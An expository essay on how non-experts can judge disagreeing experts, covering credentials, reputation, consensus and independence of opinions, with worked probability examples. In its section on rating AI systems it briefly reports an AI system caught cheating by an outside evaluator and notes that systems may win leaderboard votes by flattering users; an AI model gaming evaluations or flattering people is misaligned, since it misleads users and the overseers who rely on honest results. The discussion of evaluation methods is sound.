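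Goldman treats degrees, licences and ratings as a form of agreement between experts. He reasons that established members of a field certify trainees who have mastered the methods they consider fundamental, and who know, or at least believe, what they consider the basic facts and laws of the subject. The surgeon's certificate is therefore evidence that senior surgeons once examined her and found that she agreed with them about the basics, although they have no opinion about this patient's knee.

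Experts' agreement on the basics of their field is useful evidence only if those basics are sound. An association of astrologers could set a long and honest exam, and anyone who passed would have mastered the methods of astrology. The certificate would be good evidence that its holder agrees with other astrologers, but no evidence that any of them can predict anything.

Credentials also do little to separate two experts who both have them, though they help more when only one does. The surgeon and the physician each agreed with their examiners about the basics, but they now disagree about something else. If their credentials are equally good, the patient has more reason to trust each of them but no more reason to prefer one.

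How much a credential helps a novice judge an expert depends on how hard it is to get. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 of every 100 competent candidates pass an examination, and so do 60 of every 100 incompetent ones. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, meaning that competent candidates are about 1.6 times as likely to pass, so a pass is weak evidence of competence. Failing has a ratio of 5 ÷ 40, or one eighth, which is fairly strong evidence of incompetence. If a harder examination is passed by 50 of every 100 competent candidates and only 5 of every 100 incompetent ones, a pass has a ratio of 10, which is much stronger evidence of competence, while a failure has a ratio of about one half and is only weak evidence of incompetence. Published pass rates are a rough clue to how hard an examination is, though a high rate may only mean that weak candidates never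 enter.

### Checking a credential

A novice should first check whether a credential covers the disputed question. The surgeon's board may have tested whether she can repair cartilage safely, but the patient wants to know whether a repair is better than six months of exercises. Someone can perform an operation very well without being a good judge of who needs it. The physician's certificate may also fall short, if his exam covered exercise but not surgery.

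The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for judging questions outside one's own field. In *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, Satta (2022) discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts who do this should qualify what they say when listeners may take them to be speaking as experts. A novice can't count on experts to do so, but can ask them whether the question is in their own field.

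What a person studied can matter more than their rank. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* reports a test of the technical methods that brain researchers use. Undergraduates scored 59 per cent, while doctoral students and researchers with doctorates both scored 74. People with a first degree in a methods subject who called themselves "no expert" scored 86 per cent, while psychology graduates who called themselves experts scored 79. A novice using a ranking of credentials such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's, which places active researchers above people who only hold a doctorate, would miss this difference.

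The novice can next check the issuer. The issuer's register may show that the expert's licence has lapsed, and the novice can also find out whether the issuer ever refuses or withdraws its credentials. Levy notes that groups who attack mainstream science set up parallel institutions and prizes. If a three-year-old society gives its medal only to people who share its view of one dispute, the medal shows only that the society agrees with the winner, which the novice already knew.

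A credential's value also depends on what the candidate had to do to earn it. A certificate may require an examination, years of supervised work, a weekend course or only a fee, and its name often doesn't show which. A degree from 1990 doesn't show whether its holder has kept up with the field since.

The value of a personal recommendation also depends on what the recommender has seen. An anaesthetist who works with the surgeon every week knows whether she is careful and quick, but doesn't see the patients a year later. The family doctor does, though perhaps only those still in pain. The patient can ask each of them what they have seen of the surgeon's work, and give little weight to praise from someone who has seen none.

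### Who rates the raters?

A rating is only as reliable as the rater, and a novice who can't judge surgeons probably can't judge the people who examine surgeons either. Asking somebody else to rate the examiners raises the same question about that person. Levy makes this objection to Goldman's third kind of evidence, saying that it risks replacing the question of which expert to trust with the question of which rater to trust. He adds that where people disagree about the experts, they are unlikely to agree about the meta-experts who rate them.

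Goldman's partial answer is that the chain of raters can end in an expert whose record a novice has checked, though most novices will never trace it that far. The chain can also run through an institution. Hospitals sometimes publish results by department, and a patient who knows that a department does well has some reason to trust its choice of staff.

Levy's stronger objection is that both sides in long-running disputes have excellent credentials. He mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of campaigners against climate science. Opponents of COVID vaccines likewise point to the credentials of Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Levy observes that each side pays attention to the credentials that come from institutions it already trusts.

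Checking what a credential covers helps a novice judge Seitz. He was a physicist, and running a national academy doesn't show that someone understands the climate. The check helps less with Malone, because work on mRNA is relevant to mRNA vaccines, though inventing a technology and measuring its side effects in millions of people take different skills. Levy would reply that a novice can't reliably draw these boundaries. Climate science uses a lot of physics, and he notes how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether William Happer, another physicist who rejects the standard account of climate change, has strayed beyond his field.

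A famous expert's support proves little, because campaigners can search a whole profession for one willing ally. If 20,000 people hold a distinguished credential and one in every 1,000 rejects the standard view, there are 20 dissenters, and a campaign needs only two or three. A patient who consults two local doctors is in a better position, because nobody picked them for their opinions.

Instead of rating experts, a novice could go by a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Levy accepts that meta-analyses are useful, but unsuccessful studies often go unpublished, so the combined estimate can be much too high. Researchers can estimate how many studies are missing, but dissenters can still claim that journals kept out the studies that mattered.

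### Subjects in which only experts can recognise experts

Whether the chain of raters ends in something a novice can judge depends partly on the subject. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject obvious if an ordinary adult can judge its results. Axe throwing is obvious because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Aeronautical engineering is also obvious, because anyone can see that aeroplanes rarely crash, even though few people could follow an engineer's calculations. That safety record gives outsiders a reason to trust the field as a whole, and therefore its licences and peer review.

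Nguyen's argument justifies trusting a licence without any evidence about the person who holds it. So it can't help a passenger choose between two licensed engineers who disagree about a wing, unless the field also ranks its members and the ranking has proved reliable.

Other subjects are subtle, meaning that outsiders can't tell good results from bad. Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. A subtle subject may still be linked to an obvious one. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. A working reactor is good evidence for the physics the engineers use. It is much weaker evidence for the latest theories, which no reactor depends on, even though physicists with the same training produced both.

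Nguyen calls a subtle subject with no such links a cognitive island. His most likely examples are morality and the arts. A person with poor moral judgement won't recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on moral results the way engineering depends on physics. Some subjects are more isolated than others. Nguyen, following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, suggests that high-end finance was very hard for outsiders to check before the mortgage crash. A test did come, but too late for anyone who had relied on the experts.

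The philosopher Michael Cholbi concludes that moral advice is useless, because those who need it can't identify a good adviser and those who can identify one don't need advice. Nguyen replies that most people who ask for advice are somewhere in between. When time is short, someone with fairly sound moral judgement can sensibly defer to a friend who reaches the same conclusions much faster. They can also sensibly defer about insults to a friend who notices ones they miss. This reply doesn't help Goldman's novice, and Nguyen accepts that a complete beginner is helpless on a cognitive island.

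People with some judgement face another danger. They use their own views to choose advisers, so those whose views are badly mistaken will tend to choose advisers who confirm them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. It also prevents the community from agreeing on whose credentials count. He suggests that libertarians and progressives could agree on who is an economist but disagree about which economists are good, so neither side would accept the other's ranking as a way to settle their dispute.

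A novice can ask whether the field has ever produced anything that outsiders could see working, or whether another field with such results relies on it. If neither is true, even an impressive credential shows only that the field's members approve of the person.

### Does esteem follow accuracy?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, compared experts' ratings of each other with their results on questions with known answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people working in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants described their training and experience to each other, then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do. Each group then estimated five to ten quantities from its own subject, taken from sources such as databases and unpublished results. After discussing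 the estimates, they answered again.

Participants gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, and these ratings agreed closely with people's ratings of themselves, even in workshops where most were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. In the last two columns, a positive figure means that the more highly rated people were more accurate.

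| Workshop | Experts compared | Rating and years of experience | Rating and accuracy, before discussion | Rating and accuracy, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
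| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the correlations with accuracy is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status can't identify the accurate experts. Their data support a slightly milder conclusion, because the workshops were too small to detect a modest link. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Nine of the twelve correlations are positive, and the average across workshops, weighted by size, is about 0.18 both before and after discussion.

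A correlation of 0.18 would not help a novice much. If ratings and accuracy both follow the usual bell curve, the more highly rated of two randomly chosen experts will be the more accurate one about 56 times in 100. Those odds are roughly 1.3 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 or more from the two doctors' records. A novice who can get twenty checkable answers from each expert should give those answers more weight than the experts' reputations.

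Other researchers have found similarly weak links between credentials and accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes 76 experts who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Academic title, employer and age made no clear difference to their performance. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than the rest, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants predicted which published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Education, publications and experience showed no detectable relation to accuracy, but scores on a numeracy test showed a moderate one. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim lay outside their own area, which suggests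 that a novice should not mark an expert down for admitting it. Both results come from exploratory analyses, so they need repeating.

Nearly everyone in these studies had some relevant training, so the studies give no reason to prefer an amateur to a qualified expert. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. Credentials seem to be more useful for identifying experts than for ranking them.

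Goldman says the real expertise of mental health professionals is scientifically very much in doubt despite their credentials, and he cites *House of Cards* (1994), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, as a devastating critique of them. Therapists work in poor conditions for learning, because many clients would have recovered anyway and those who get worse may stop coming. Therapy could still help people even if credentials didn't indicate which therapists were better, so a client could have good reason to see a therapist without having any reason to pay extra for one with more certificates.

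### How reputations go wrong when records are public

Esteem might follow accuracy better if experts could see each other's records. Huang, in *Track Records*, tests this with a computer simulation. A community of agents tries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, which stands for any proportion that scientists might want to know, such as how many patients a drug helps. There are six possible answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and each agent gives each answer a probability. Each of the 100 rounds goes as follows:

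1. Every agent predicts the chance of heads, tosses the coin once and revises its probabilities. The revisions contain random errors, which are larger for some agents than for others, so the agents differ in skill.
2. Each prediction earns a score of 1 minus the square of its error. An agent that gave heads a 30 per cent chance scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails. An agent's average score so far is its track record, which everyone can see.
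3. Every agent picks the agents with the best records as its informants. The choosiest agents consult only the top 5 per cent, and the least choosy consult the top half.
4. Every agent mixes its informants' average opinion with its own. Some rely almost entirely on their own evidence and others almost entirely on their informants.

Huang measures an agent's standing by how much others seek it out, giving more weight to seekers who are good at picking informants. She then compares standing with the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, averaged over 600 runs. In a comparison version, agents choose informants in the same way but ignore what they say, and standing soon becomes a good guide to accuracy. When agents listen to their informants, standing becomes a much poorer guide, and the community's beliefs become less accurate on average.

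According to Huang, the problem starts in the early rounds, when a good record is mostly luck. Other agents adopt the lucky agents' opinions, and soon everyone holds similar opinions. After that, it is hard to tell them apart, even with perfect records, because luck hides the small differences in accuracy. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and one agent predicts 70 per cent and another 72. The first will score better by an average of 0.0004 per toss. A single extra tail in 100 tosses lowers an agent's average by about 0.004, which is ten times as much.

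Two changes support this explanation. When agents wait until round 51 before consulting anyone, average accuracy improves greatly. Standing also becomes as good a guide as in the comparison version, though it becomes a worse guide again as opinions converge. When half the agents choose their informants at random, accuracy improves modestly, and so does standing as a guide.

Other simulations give more hopeful results. Huang discusses one by Bruner and Holman in which agents learn slowly whom to consult, see only the results of those they consulted, and can change how many they listen to. The most reliable agents end up studying the world directly while the others consult them. *The emergent basis of expert trust* describes a model that takes real probability judgements as input. Its agents also learn whom to trust by interacting, and sharing reputations makes the group more accurate and better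 at finding its most successful members. Reputation therefore seems to work when trust grows slowly but fail when everyone quickly trusts the early leaders.

Huang suggests this may have happened with celebrated early findings in psychology that later researchers couldn't repeat, though she doesn't claim that any real field has gone wrong this way. Her result weakens esteem as evidence more than it weakens records, because the damage comes from experts adopting each other's opinions. A patient who reads two surgeons' records doesn't change what either surgeon believes. A novice can ask how a reputation began and whether checkable successes have followed. A scientist famous for one striking result from twenty years ago may owe much of that fame to people who never tested the result.

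### Ratings of AI systems

Developers sometimes announce that an AI system has passed a professional examination. A lawyer who passes the bar examination has usually learned much that the examiners didn't ask about, so the pass is evidence of wider ability. An AI system's abilities are less even, so its pass is weaker evidence of wider ability. The questions may also have been in its training data.

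User-vote leaderboards rate AI systems by popularity. A visitor types in a question, sees answers from two unnamed systems and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Votes are good evidence of what visitors like, and decent evidence of correctness when visitors can check the answers, for example by running a piece of code. But a visitor who asks a medical question without knowing the answer is a novice choosing between two experts by how well each one writes. More votes make the ranking more precise but don't make these voters better informed, and a system may gain votes by flattering them.

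Small leads on a leaderboard also mean little. Many sites use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 of every 100 comparisons and a 20-point lead means winning about 53. A user should also find out who funds the site, and whether developers can enter several versions privately and publish only the best result.

Outside evaluators have more skill than most voters, but their access limits what they can learn. METR could catch GPT-5.6 Sol cheating because it saw how the system had reached its results, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own scores to compare the system with its rivals. METR also published its least flattering estimate of the system, which a rater trying to please OpenAI might not have done. Evaluators should report which version they tested, for how long, and whether the developer could block publication.

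A novice also needs to know what the evaluator was looking for. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so no developer pays for its verdicts, but it concentrates on security risks such as a system's ability to break into computers. Its finding that a system is good at hacking doesn't help the shop owner judge whether it understands sales tax.

Developers have the best access to their own systems, but also the strongest interest in how the results look. Their reports are most useful for details only they can supply and for admissions of problems. OpenAI's finding that faults in SWE-bench Verified made scores on it unreliable is easier to believe because the company had been reporting those scores itself. When a developer announces that its system leads on a dozen tests, the user can ask how many tests it ran in total.

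An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures. A law can require an audit, or developers can agree to one, as several large companies did in a voluntary accord in 2026. A voluntary auditor may have no power to demand documents, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid a strict one. Even a thorough audit may show only that a company's controls work, which is perhaps a reason to trust the company with a user's data, but not to trust its system's answers.

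### AI systems as raters

People also use AI systems to judge claims, experts and other AI systems, which again raises the question of who rates the raters. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes this problem for systems that detect misinformation. To know that a flagged claim is false, the designers must know that the system is reliable, but to know that, they must already know that the claims it flags are false. They can escape this circle only if they have an independent way to find out the truth.

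Designers could check the system's verdicts by hand, but only a small fraction of them. They could also test whether the system agrees with experts on settled questions. But according to the paper, settled facts, such as that the sun is a star, tend to be the easy ones. A system could get all of those right and still be unreliable on questions that divide the experts, which are the ones a novice needs a rater for.

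The same paper points out that such systems mostly detect general features of misinformation, so they can miss a false claim that lacks those features and reject a true one that has them. Similarly, an AI system that rates researchers by general signs of good research, such as results that other laboratories can easily repeat, could underrate a field scientist whose methods suit one place and one purpose.

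Using one AI system to grade another is cheap, and it can work well when the grader has a correct answer to compare with. Without one, the grader may rate a fluent mistake too highly, especially one it would have made itself. In OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench Pro, engineers found about a quarter more broken tasks than a review done mostly by AI agents did.

The shop owner could test an AI grader on some of her 40 settled tax questions before she relies on it. She would show it one right and one wrong answer to each question, without saying which is which, and count how often it picks the right one. She should then swap the order of the answers in each pair and test it again. If it often picks a different answer, the order is influencing its verdicts.

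## Counting how many experts agree, and how independent they are

When the surgeon and the physician have equally good credentials, other specialists' opinions might help the patient choose between them. Suppose the patient asks five more specialists, and four recommend exercises. Most people would go with the majority, and Goldman sees the appeal. If every expert's opinion deserves some trust until there is reason to doubt it, each extra opinion should add weight to its side. A novice who knows nothing else about the experts would then have to agree with the larger group.

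Goldman reads a formal theory by the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner as giving some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. Under the theory, each such person moves the listener towards their own view, so views held by more people have more influence.

Goldman gives three cases in which greater numbers add no evidence. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four accepted it uncritically. Goldman also says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice would have no more reason to believe them. He assumes here that the novice knows roughly what most philosophers know about how the two groups form their beliefs, and that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

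Followers who believe whatever their guru believes add no evidence to the guru's opinion, however reliable they are. If the guru is right nine times out of ten, so is every follower, but they are all wrong in the same cases. So a defender of numbers can't justify counting the followers by replying that experts, unlike people who spread rumours, have shown themselves to be reliable.

### When a second opinion adds weight

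Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Let X and Y be two experts who both endorse a claim. The probability that both endorse it is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X has. This holds whether the claim is true or false, so:

ratio for both = X's ratio × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

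The part in brackets is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, both chances are 1, and Y adds nothing. Goldman points out that Y could agree with X only 80 or 40 per cent of the time and still add nothing, as long as the rate is the same for true claims and false ones. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

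Suppose X endorses 80 of every 100 true claims and 20 of every 100 false ones, a ratio of 4. The table shows what Y's agreement adds for a novice who starts at even odds.

| How Y decides | Chance of agreeing with X on a true claim | Chance of agreeing with X on a false claim | Ratio for both | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges separately, as accurately as X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 94% |
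| Copies X half the time, otherwise judges separately | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 | 86% |
| Always copies X | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Copies X half the time, otherwise gives no opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 80% |

An expert who copies X half the time and otherwise judges separately can agree with X by copying or by reaching the same verdict separately. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, so this expert's agreement raises X's ratio from 4 to 6.

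Suppose that a leader and four blind followers recommend exercises, and two specialists who judged separately recommend an operation. Individually, all seven are equally accurate. The five have a combined ratio of 4 and the two have a ratio of 16, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the smaller group. If each follower copies the leader only half the time, the five have a ratio of 4 × 1.5⁴, or about 20, and narrowly outweigh the two. The novice can't tell which side has the better evidence just by counting experts, because a moderate change in how much the followers copy can reverse the answer.

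In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett points out that reliable people often agree simply because they are reliable, so agreement alone is not a sign of copying. Two doctors who are each right five times out of six and never influence each other will agree about 72 per cent of the time. A better test for copying is whether they also make the same mistakes.

### How a second opinion can be independent

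Goldman describes two ways Y could come to agree with X and still be able to catch X's mistakes. Y may have reached the view without X, as when two people witness the same event from different places, or two laboratories run separate experiments. If X misread the evidence, Y may still have read it correctly. Or Y may have started from X's reasons but examined them critically, perhaps answering objections that X never considered. In the knee case, another surgeon might examine the patient before hearing anyone else's advice, or she might read the first surgeon's letter, suspect that the pain comes from the hip, and test the hip before agreeing.

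Critical examination is harder for a novice to confirm, because people who gave in to a colleague will also say they thought about it. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, suggests asking how likely someone was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. The novice should answer using what they know about the two people, ignoring the fact that one persuaded the other. If the persuader is very charismatic, the two likelihoods may be nearly the same, and the persuaded person's agreement adds little. It adds more if that person usually enjoys contradicting the persuader.

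The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent when there is no evidence either way. His general principle is that if we know nothing about whether some factor affects a probability, we may assume that it doesn't until we learn otherwise. A novice could therefore treat one expert's opinion as having no effect on another's, and just count how many experts are on each side. Goldman replies that novices do know something relevant, because anyone can know, without knowing the field, that people who work in the same field commonly influence each other or are influenced by the same third person.

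Goldman seems right, but his reply doesn't justify assuming that everybody is copying. He says that a novice may often presume some independence among scientists, because scientists can be expected to criticise each other. This presumption would be unreasonable only if scientists' beliefs came entirely from negotiation with other scientists and never reflected nature, an extreme view that Goldman rejects. He concludes that numbers may settle the matter when all or almost all the other experts agree with one side. When the sides are closer in size, which he thinks is much more common, the novice will often have no good reason to go with the larger one.

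### Followers who chose their leader well

Unlike the followers of Goldman's guru, who would believe anything he told them, many people who defer to an expert have chosen that expert carefully. The philosopher David Coady thinks this undermines what he calls Goldman's non-independence principle, the claim that a listener who knows several people's opinions are totally dependent should be swayed by only one of them. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

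According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman assumes that the probabilities in his formula are fixed, so that the claim is no more probable given both opinions than given X's alone. Coady objects that these probabilities measure how strongly it is rational for the novice to believe something on their evidence, so they can change when the novice learns that Y agrees. Suppose people who seem sensible all rely on one weather forecaster because they know her forecasts have been good. Their own knowledge of the weather adds nothing to her forecast for tomorrow, but a newcomer who sees that they trust her has more reason to trust her too. As Coady puts it, they may be bad forecasters but good judges of forecasters, or in Goldman's terms, meta-experts.

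An invented example shows how much such followers can add. A newcomer thinks there is an even chance that the forecaster is any good. If she is good, she endorses 80 of every 100 true claims and 20 of every 100 false ones, as X did. If she isn't, she endorses half of each, so her endorsement is not evidence either way. Averaging the two possibilities, she is about 1.9 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one (0.65 ÷ 0.35).

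Now the newcomer meets a neighbour who checked the forecaster's record before deciding whether to rely on her. His check would lead him to follow 90 of every 100 good forecasters and 30 of every 100 useless ones. If he had decided not to rely on her, he would have no opinion about the weather. Learning that he follows her raises the probability that she is good from 50 to 75 per cent, and the ratio for her endorsement rises from 1.9 to about 2.6. His agreement therefore counts as evidence, even though he repeats whatever she says and has never thought about tomorrow's weather himself.

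Goldman's inequality still holds in this example. On the newcomer's information, the chance that the neighbour agrees with the forecaster is about 67 per cent if her claim is true and 47 per cent if it is false, because a true claim is more likely to have come from a good forecaster, and he is more likely to follow a good one. So from the newcomer's point of view, the neighbour is not a non-discriminating reflector. The formula works as long as the novice includes their own doubts about the leader in the probabilities. Even if the neighbour repeats everything the forecaster says, it does not follow that his agreement is worthless.

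But there is a limit to how much followers of this kind can add. If three neighbours had each checked the forecaster's record separately, the ratio would rise to about 3.7. With a thousand such neighbours it would come very close to 4, but it could never exceed 4, because that is the ratio her opinion gives someone who is certain that she is good. A second good forecaster who worked separately would take it to 16. So Coady is right that followers who chose well can count, though Goldman is also right that they can't replace independent judgement. They matter most when the novice knows little about the leader, and they add almost nothing once the novice has checked the leader's record.

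Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds his argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Alexandra thinks a layperson should side with the majority even in the extreme case where most climate scientists merely accepted what a few colleagues had found, while a smaller number of dissenters had each examined the evidence for themselves. This is because climate scientists are good judges of who in their field knows what they are talking about. Even scientists in other fields understand scientific method well enough to have some of this ability.

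Whether this follows depends on what the majority did before siding with their colleagues. If they never looked at the dissenters' work, their trust is evidence only that the leaders are good. The evidence would then still favor two good dissenters, with a combined ratio of 16, over a single leader, with a ratio of 4. But if the majority examined the dissenters' work and found it incompetent, their judgment is also evidence against the dissenters. If the novice concludes that the dissenters' opinions are worth nothing, their ratio falls to 1 and the evidence favors the leader. So a novice should ask whether the people who defer to one side have seriously considered the other.

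### Whether rumours improve as they spread

Coady also defends rumours, which Goldman had used as an example of worthless repetition. According to Alexandra, Coady argues that people don't like to look gullible or badly informed, so they are less likely to pass on a story they find implausible. Each person who hears a rumour therefore acts as a filter. Coady concludes that, except in special circumstances, we have more reason to believe a rumour the further it has spread.

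Alexandra objects that people may find a story plausible without having good evidence for it. If a group shares false beliefs, a false rumour that fits those beliefs will spread easily. Alexandra's example is the blood libel, the accusation that Jews murdered Christian children for ritual purposes, which flourished among antisemitic populations in medieval Europe. In Goldman's terms, a hearer who repeats a story adds weight to it only if they are more likely to repeat it when it is true than when it is false. Hearers who judge a story by their prejudices may be just as likely to repeat a false one, or more likely if it suits those prejudices better.

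Rumours at work seem to be more reliable. Alexandra cites research going back to the 1940s which found that they tend to be accurate and become more accurate as they circulate. The people who hear them often have something to lose by believing a false one, several colleagues usually know something relevant, and everybody knows who is unreliable. A novice can look for the same conditions among experts. For example, surgeons who must redo each other's failed operations have a reason to find out whether a colleague's favourite technique works before they recommend it.

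### Agreement that could have been predicted

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady. Many writers on disagreement accept the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing, but she thinks no version of it works for people who are equally well informed and equally capable. Barnett quotes Adam Elga, who calls a principle of this kind "completely uncontroversial", and Thomas Kelly, who disagrees with Elga about much else but says that numbers mean little without independence.

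Barnett explains her argument with students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the opposite one, but Chad copied his from Beth. Lackey asks how he copied it. If he checked Beth's reasoning before accepting her answer, or first made sure that she was good at logic, he exercised some judgement of his own. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and thinks it gives his opinion some weight, so the principle is false in this case. If he copied without thinking, his opinion is worthless, but she says this is because he was irrational and so was not Beth's equal in the first place, which makes the principle unnecessary.

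Barnett replies with an example about determining the sex of chickens. Dawn uses a method based on how the chicken moves its head, and millions of other people use one based on how it walks. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male. Barnett thinks an onlooker should consider both equally likely, which seems right. The millions are each as rational as Dawn and have not copied from each other, but together they provide only as much evidence as one of them, because they all used the same method and were bound to get the same answer.

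Barnett concludes that one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the circumstances, but not yet the result, could have predicted the first with certainty from the second. Whether an opinion counts as dependent therefore varies with what the predictor knows. If we know that Chad always copies Beth's exam answers, his answer tells us nothing new. If we know only that he would copy her after satisfying himself that she was good at logic, we couldn't be sure that he would agree, so his agreement is some evidence that she passed his check. If we already know that she passed, his copying adds nothing. Barnett notes that if Chad fell ill and missed the exam, his good opinion of Beth would be worth just as much.

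When experts follow a leader they chose well, it seems best for a novice to count their choice once, as evidence that the leader is reliable, and not again when they repeat the leader's views. If ten specialists are known to trust the same senior surgeon and all ten repeat her advice about one knee, the novice has ten endorsements of the surgeon but only one opinion about the knee.

Autonomy in Lackey's sense doesn't guarantee extra weight either. Coady illustrates what he considers the truth behind Goldman's principle with what economists call information cascades. Suppose that 100 people announce in turn which of two answers they believe. Each has a private clue that is right 80 per cent of the time, and each hears everyone who spoke before. If the first two people name the same answer, the third should join them even if their own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one.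 So should everyone after that. Everyone has weighed the evidence sensibly, but the 100 announcements rest on two clues and have a ratio of 16, the same as two independent experts.

The same reasoning applies to someone who relies on a group. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three reliable friends who work separately and adopts the majority's answer. She may be more accurate than any of them, but a person who already knows what the three friends think learns nothing from her. An expert who has read all the studies and reports what most of them found is like Dawn. The expert is an excellent person to consult, but a novice should not count her opinion as an additional study.

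Two experts' agreement can be stronger evidence when they tend to make different mistakes than when they judge independently. Barnett imagines that Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six but disagree as often as that accuracy allows. Both are right two thirds of the time, and exactly one is wrong the rest of the time, so if they agree they must be right. If they judged independently, their agreement would make the answer about 96 per cent likely to be right. Real people are unlikely to be such perfect opposites, but Barnett thinks milder cases almost certainly occur, for example between people with complementary skills. He grants that they may be rarer than cases in which people tend to make the same mistakes. A surgeon who tends to recommend too many operations and a physician who tends to recommend too few will rarely be wrong together. If both advise an operation, the patient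 has better evidence than if two surgeons did.

### Proper reliance and herding

Levy accepts that agreement among experts is evidence and that novices can often find out about it. The news media report the consensus on climate change, and anyone can look up how often other researchers cite a paper. But people who reject a consensus often admit that it exists and argue that it arose in the wrong way. They accuse climate scientists of groupthink, or of hiding their doubts because of political pressure. They can object to citation counts in the same way, since scientists cite the people their community takes seriously and tend to ignore those they regard as cranks. The novice then has to judge whether the experts are independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence.

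Levy thinks that judging how independent experts are takes expertise in their field, because good science involves a lot of dependence. Most papers have several authors, some have hundreds, and one author often can't repeat another's part of the work. A biologist uses the theory of evolution without being an expert on it, and would doubt a hypothesis of her own that conflicted with it. She probably ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have given them up. The proper amount of reliance varies between and within fields, and computational linguists probably rely on others in different ways from people who study glaciers. Levy adds that laypeople often think scientists should rarely defer to each other, so they may mistake ordinary scientific practice for something improper.

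He is right that a novice can't measure how independent the members of a field are, but the novice doesn't always need to. An expert who simply follows another's opinion adds no support for it but doesn't take any away, so a consensus is at least as well supported as the best separately formed opinion within it. If hundreds of experts disagree with three equally competent dissenters, the majority needs the equivalent of only four independent opinions to be better supported, even if the dissenters are fully independent. To show that the majority is no better supported, a critic has to argue that its hundreds of opinions rest on three or fewer separate lines of evidence, or that something, such as a bias shared by the whole field, led the experts into the same mistake.

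A novice can get some evidence on whether that is plausible without judging the science itself. They can find out whether the research was done in different countries, with different instruments and by competing teams. They can also find out whether the experts disagree openly about other questions in the field, since experts who argue constantly are less likely to agree on one point merely out of deference. A determined critic could still say that the rival teams all trained in the same places. This evidence is also much less useful when the experts split 60 to 40, because the novice would then need to know how dependent the experts on each side are on one another, and Levy's objection applies fully.

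The patient's situation is easier because there are only a few specialists, and the patient can ask each one how they reached their view. One may have examined the knee, another may have read only the surgeon's letter, and two may be following the same national guideline. If those two agree, their agreement counts as one opinion, that of the people who wrote the guideline, unless one of the doctors noticed something about this knee that might have made the guideline unsuitable. The patient can also get a more independent opinion by asking the next specialist to look at the scan and write down a recommendation before seeing anyone else's.

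### Whether people notice a repeated source

When several people agree, readers don't always consider how many independent sources those people relied on. *The Illusion of Consensus*, a 2019 paper by the psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil, reports four experiments that compared two kinds of agreement. In one, several independent primary sources reached the same conclusion. In the other, several reports took their conclusion from a single primary source. Participants were equally confident in both conclusions, even when they had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

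The participants seem to have understood the principle without applying it. A later paper by Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes, *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022), suggests one reason. People may not be sure that the supposedly independent sources are independent. When the researchers made clear that these sources had used separate data, participants found them more convincing than repeated ones.

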